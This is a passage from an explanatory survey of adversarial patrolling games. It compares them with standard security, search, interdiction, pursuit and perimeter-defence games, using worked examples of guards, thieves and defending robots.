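*Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* also gives an upper limit for any graph on which every vertex is a target. If the patroller catches intruders at *t* with probability at least *V*, she must visit *t* at least *V* times on average in every *d*(*t*) turns. She therefore spends at least *V*/*d*(*t*) of her turns there. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so

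*V* ≤ 1 / Σ<sub>*t*</sub> 1/*d*(*t*).

With *n* targets and windows of one turn, the limit is 1/*n*, the same as in a standard game with one resource and *n* equally valuable targets. For the three houses, the limit is 2/3, which the fixed circuit reaches only if the guard is hidden from the attacker.

### Does the difference depend on unlimited waiting?

In 2012, Basilico and colleagues argued that their game cannot be reduced to these one-decision games, because the intruder can watch the patrol in progress and wait indefinitely before attacking. The argument relies on both abilities, but watching seems to matter more.

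Gatti's robber waited only one turn. If he had waited without looking, his chance of success would have risen from 1/3 to 4/9 instead of 2/3.

A patrolling game fits the standard model if the attacker cannot see the patroller and her shift has a fixed length. The modeller can treat each combination of a place and an attack's starting time as a separate target, such as "the vault at ten o'clock" or "the vault at eleven". Each possible walk is then a schedule that covers all the attacks it would intercept. There may be an enormous number of schedules, but each side still makes only one decision.

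Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues (2019), in *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games*, kept the deadline and varied what the intruder sees. Their intruder walks from an entrance to a target within a fixed time. At every moment the guard earns a reward that can depend on how close he is and how well lit, and he tries to keep the total low. They considered three cases:

| What the intruder knows | How he finds his best route | How the guard finds her best patrol |
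|---|---|---|
| Her exact route | Shortest path | Linear program with some whole-number variables |
| Only her probabilities | Shortest path | Linear program |
| Her probabilities, and her position at each moment | A new decision at every step | Program with products of unknowns |

In the second case, the attacker has the same knowledge as in the standard security game, and this case is the easiest to solve. The third case again involves the products that made the 2012 game hard to solve, even though nobody can wait forever. This is partly because Kira and colleagues let the guard's choice depend only on the time and her position. If it could depend on her whole route so far, a linear program could solve the game, but it would need variables for every possible route.

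Unlimited waiting matters when the patroller's weak moments are rare. Suppose a guard protects her rooms well but takes a break, at random, on one turn in a hundred, and any theft that begins during a break succeeds. A thief who can wait forever is certain to see a break eventually, while one who has only ten turns has about a 10% chance of seeing one. The guard's result in the 2012 model therefore depends on her breaks, which understates how well she protects the rooms if real thieves have to hurry.

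Basilico and colleagues also qualify the claim that the game cannot be reduced. Once they fix how many past moves the patroller remembers, they rewrite the game so that each side decides once. The patroller chooses a table of probabilities, and the attacker chooses a rule such as "enter A when she is at B" or stays out. The usual methods for coverage probabilities cannot solve this version, however. In a standard game, mixing two strategies equally gives each target the average of its two coverage probabilities, but averaging two patrol tables does not average the capture probabilities, as the clockwise and anticlockwise guards showed.

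### When do leader–follower and Nash strategies coincide?

A defender who doesn't know whether she is being watched would like a leader–follower strategy that is also a Nash strategy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that, in a standard game with a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, even if the game is not zero-sum. If there are several equilibria, she can use her strategy from any of them, whichever one the attacker plays.

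The defender's leader–follower strategies are also Nash strategies if each resource is free to cover only some of the targets in its group. Suppose such a strategy left the attacker with more than the minimum she can hold him to. She could switch to a strategy that gives him the minimum, then remove just enough coverage from the targets he used to prefer that he prefers them again. Those targets would still have more coverage than before, so she would be better off, and the original strategy could not have been her best.

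The condition holds for airport checkpoints, where each unit covers one place, but fails for air marshals, who have to fly the whole tour. A marshal could in principle leave one leg unprotected by travelling as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to not intervene in a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe this. In experiments with a single attack, the leader–follower strategy was nearly always a Nash strategy even when the condition failed.

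A patroller on a graph can be in the same position as an air marshal. Suppose a hidden guard spends each night on one of two fixed rounds. The east round always catches a thief in room A but catches one in room B only half the time. The west round passes neither room. Room A is worth 3 to the thief and 1 to the guard, room B is worth 2 to the thief and 10 to the guard, and the penalty for being caught is negligible.

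If the guard commits to walking east on half the nights, the thief gains 1.5 on average from attacking either room. He attacks A, and she loses 1/2 on average. If she can't commit, she has no reason to walk west, because he never attacks B, so she walks east every night. He then attacks B, and she loses 5.

Now suppose she can leave A out of the east round. She walks east every night but skips A on one night in three, which makes each room worth 1 to him. If she commits to this patrol, he attacks A and she loses only 1/3. The patrol is also a Nash strategy, because if he always attacked B, she would have no reason to change it.

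A patroller doesn't need this freedom in the 2012 game if her patrol deters the intruder, because any such patrol is also a Nash strategy. The intruder has no reason to attack, and as long as he stays away, every patrol gives her the same payoff. This works because patrolling costs nothing in that game. A museum that pays its guard, by contrast, could save the wages by not patrolling if no thief were going to come.

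When an attacker can hit several targets at once, the defender's strategy with commitment can differ from her strategy without it, even if each resource covers a single target. In an example from *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, the defender has one guard and the attacker can hit two of three targets. If the first target is attacked, she loses 11 if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the others, she loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. With commitment, she guards the first target two-thirds of the time to keep the attacker away from it, and loses 5 on average. Without commitment, she leaves it unguarded, because guarding it saves only 1 once he attacks it, and she loses 12.5 on average. The 2012 patrolling game has no targets where guarding saves so little of the loss, because a capture always saves the target's full value.

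### Search, pursuit and other related games

Patrolling games also share features with several older families of games. The table gives the usual form of each, though individual papers vary.

| Model | Who moves | Does time matter? | Do targets differ in value? | Outcomes | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling game | Patroller; the intruder stays at his target | Yes, through the detection window | Often | Capture, penetration, sometimes no attack | Leader–follower equilibrium, or the value if zero-sum |
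| Standard security game | Nobody | No | Yes | Attack on a covered or uncovered target | Leader–follower equilibrium |
| Search game | Searcher | Yes | No | Hider found, sooner or later | Value of a zero-sum game |
| Ambush game | Evader | Sometimes | No | Evader caught or gets past | Value of a zero-sum game |
| Infiltration game | Both | Yes | No | Intruder caught or reaches his goal | Value of a zero-sum game |
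| Interdiction game | Evader, sometimes the pursuers too | In some versions | Usually not | Evader stopped or gets through | Value or leader–follower equilibrium |
| Frequency-based patrolling | Patrollers; there is no opponent | Yes, through the gaps between visits | Sometimes | Long or short gaps | Best route by some measure |
| Pursuit game | Both | Yes | No targets | Evader caught or stays free | Best play by both sides |
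| Perimeter-defence game | Both | Yes, through the players' speeds | No | Attacker crosses or is kept out | Conditions under which one side can force a win |

Basilico and colleagues describe their game as a combination of three of these families. As in a search game, one player moves while the other stays put, at least once the attack has begun. As in an interdiction game, the patroller tries to stop the intruder from achieving his aim, and in the version with walking intruders she can catch him on the way. The game takes its unequal targets from the standard security game.

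A hider in a search game only has to avoid being found, while an attacker in a patrolling game also needs time to complete the attack. Many search games therefore measure how long the search takes, whereas the outcome of most patrolling games depends only on whether the patroller arrives before a deadline. Patrolling games are closer to search games when the damage grows with each turn before the attack is discovered.

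Frequency-based patrolling resembles the search for a fixed route, but it usually minimises the average or longest gap between visits rather than keeping the gaps at each target within that target's window. On the star with three targets, minimising the longest gap gives the six-turn round, even when a window of four turns at A requires the eight-turn round.

Interdiction games can start after the crime has happened, rather than before it. In *MLN-EIGS* (Samanta, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), police know where a crime took place and try to intercept the criminal before he reaches one of several exits from a road network. Both sides move, and the police catch him if a unit is at the same junction at the same time. The model has a copy of the road network for every time step, so the same junction at noon and at 12:01 counts as two different positions. The game has no detection window because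 the criminal does not have to stop anywhere.

In Samanta and colleagues' leader–follower model, the police get 1 for an interception and the criminal gets 1 for an escape. The payoffs always add up to one, so committing to the best mixed strategy gives the police no advantage, although Samanta and colleagues present the model as more realistic than earlier zero-sum ones. To find the criminal's best route, they multiply his chances of getting past each junction and take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. The multiplication is exact only if the encounters are independent. Suppose the police choose equally between two plans, one of which meets his route at two junctions and the other at none. He escapes half the time, but multiplying his 1/2 chance of getting past each junction gives 1/4.

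In pursuit games, the pursuer usually sees the evader and chases him. Basilico and colleagues judged in 2009 that these games were not directly comparable with patrolling, partly because the evader only wants to avoid capture. An evader can win by running away and never returning, but an intruder who does this has only avoided capture without carrying out an attack.

Perimeter-defence games are closer to patrolling games because the attacker wants to get in, but they differ in that the defenders know where he is. In *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, Otte and Groß (2026) study an attacker who starts right beside a closed boundary and runs along it looking for a gap. Each of the *n* defenders blocks a stretch of length *b* and moves at speed *s*, while the attacker moves at a higher speed *s*<sub>a</sub>.

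The nearest defender runs alongside the attacker and blocks him for up to *b*/(*s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*) time units before he outruns her stretch. Meanwhile, the next defender runs towards them, closing the gap at speed 2*s*. She arrives in time if the gap is at most 2*sb*/(*s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*). Adding up *n* stretches and *n* − 1 such gaps gives the longest boundary that the defenders can hold:

*nb* + (*n* − 1) × 2*sb*/(*s*<sub>a</sub> − *s*).

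Suppose four robots guard a 100-metre fence and each blocks 10 metres. If the attacker is twice as fast as they are, the three gaps between them can each be 20 metres long, so the robots can hold 40 + 60 = 100 metres. If he is three times as fast, they can hold only 70 metres, and he always gets in. Neither side needs to randomise, because the robots can see him and respond to his every move. Otte and Groß assume that the robots start in the best positions and that the attacker crosses as soon as he finds a gap. Robots that patrol without seeing the attacker rely on the time he needs to get through the fence, so under these assumptions they could stop him only by luck.
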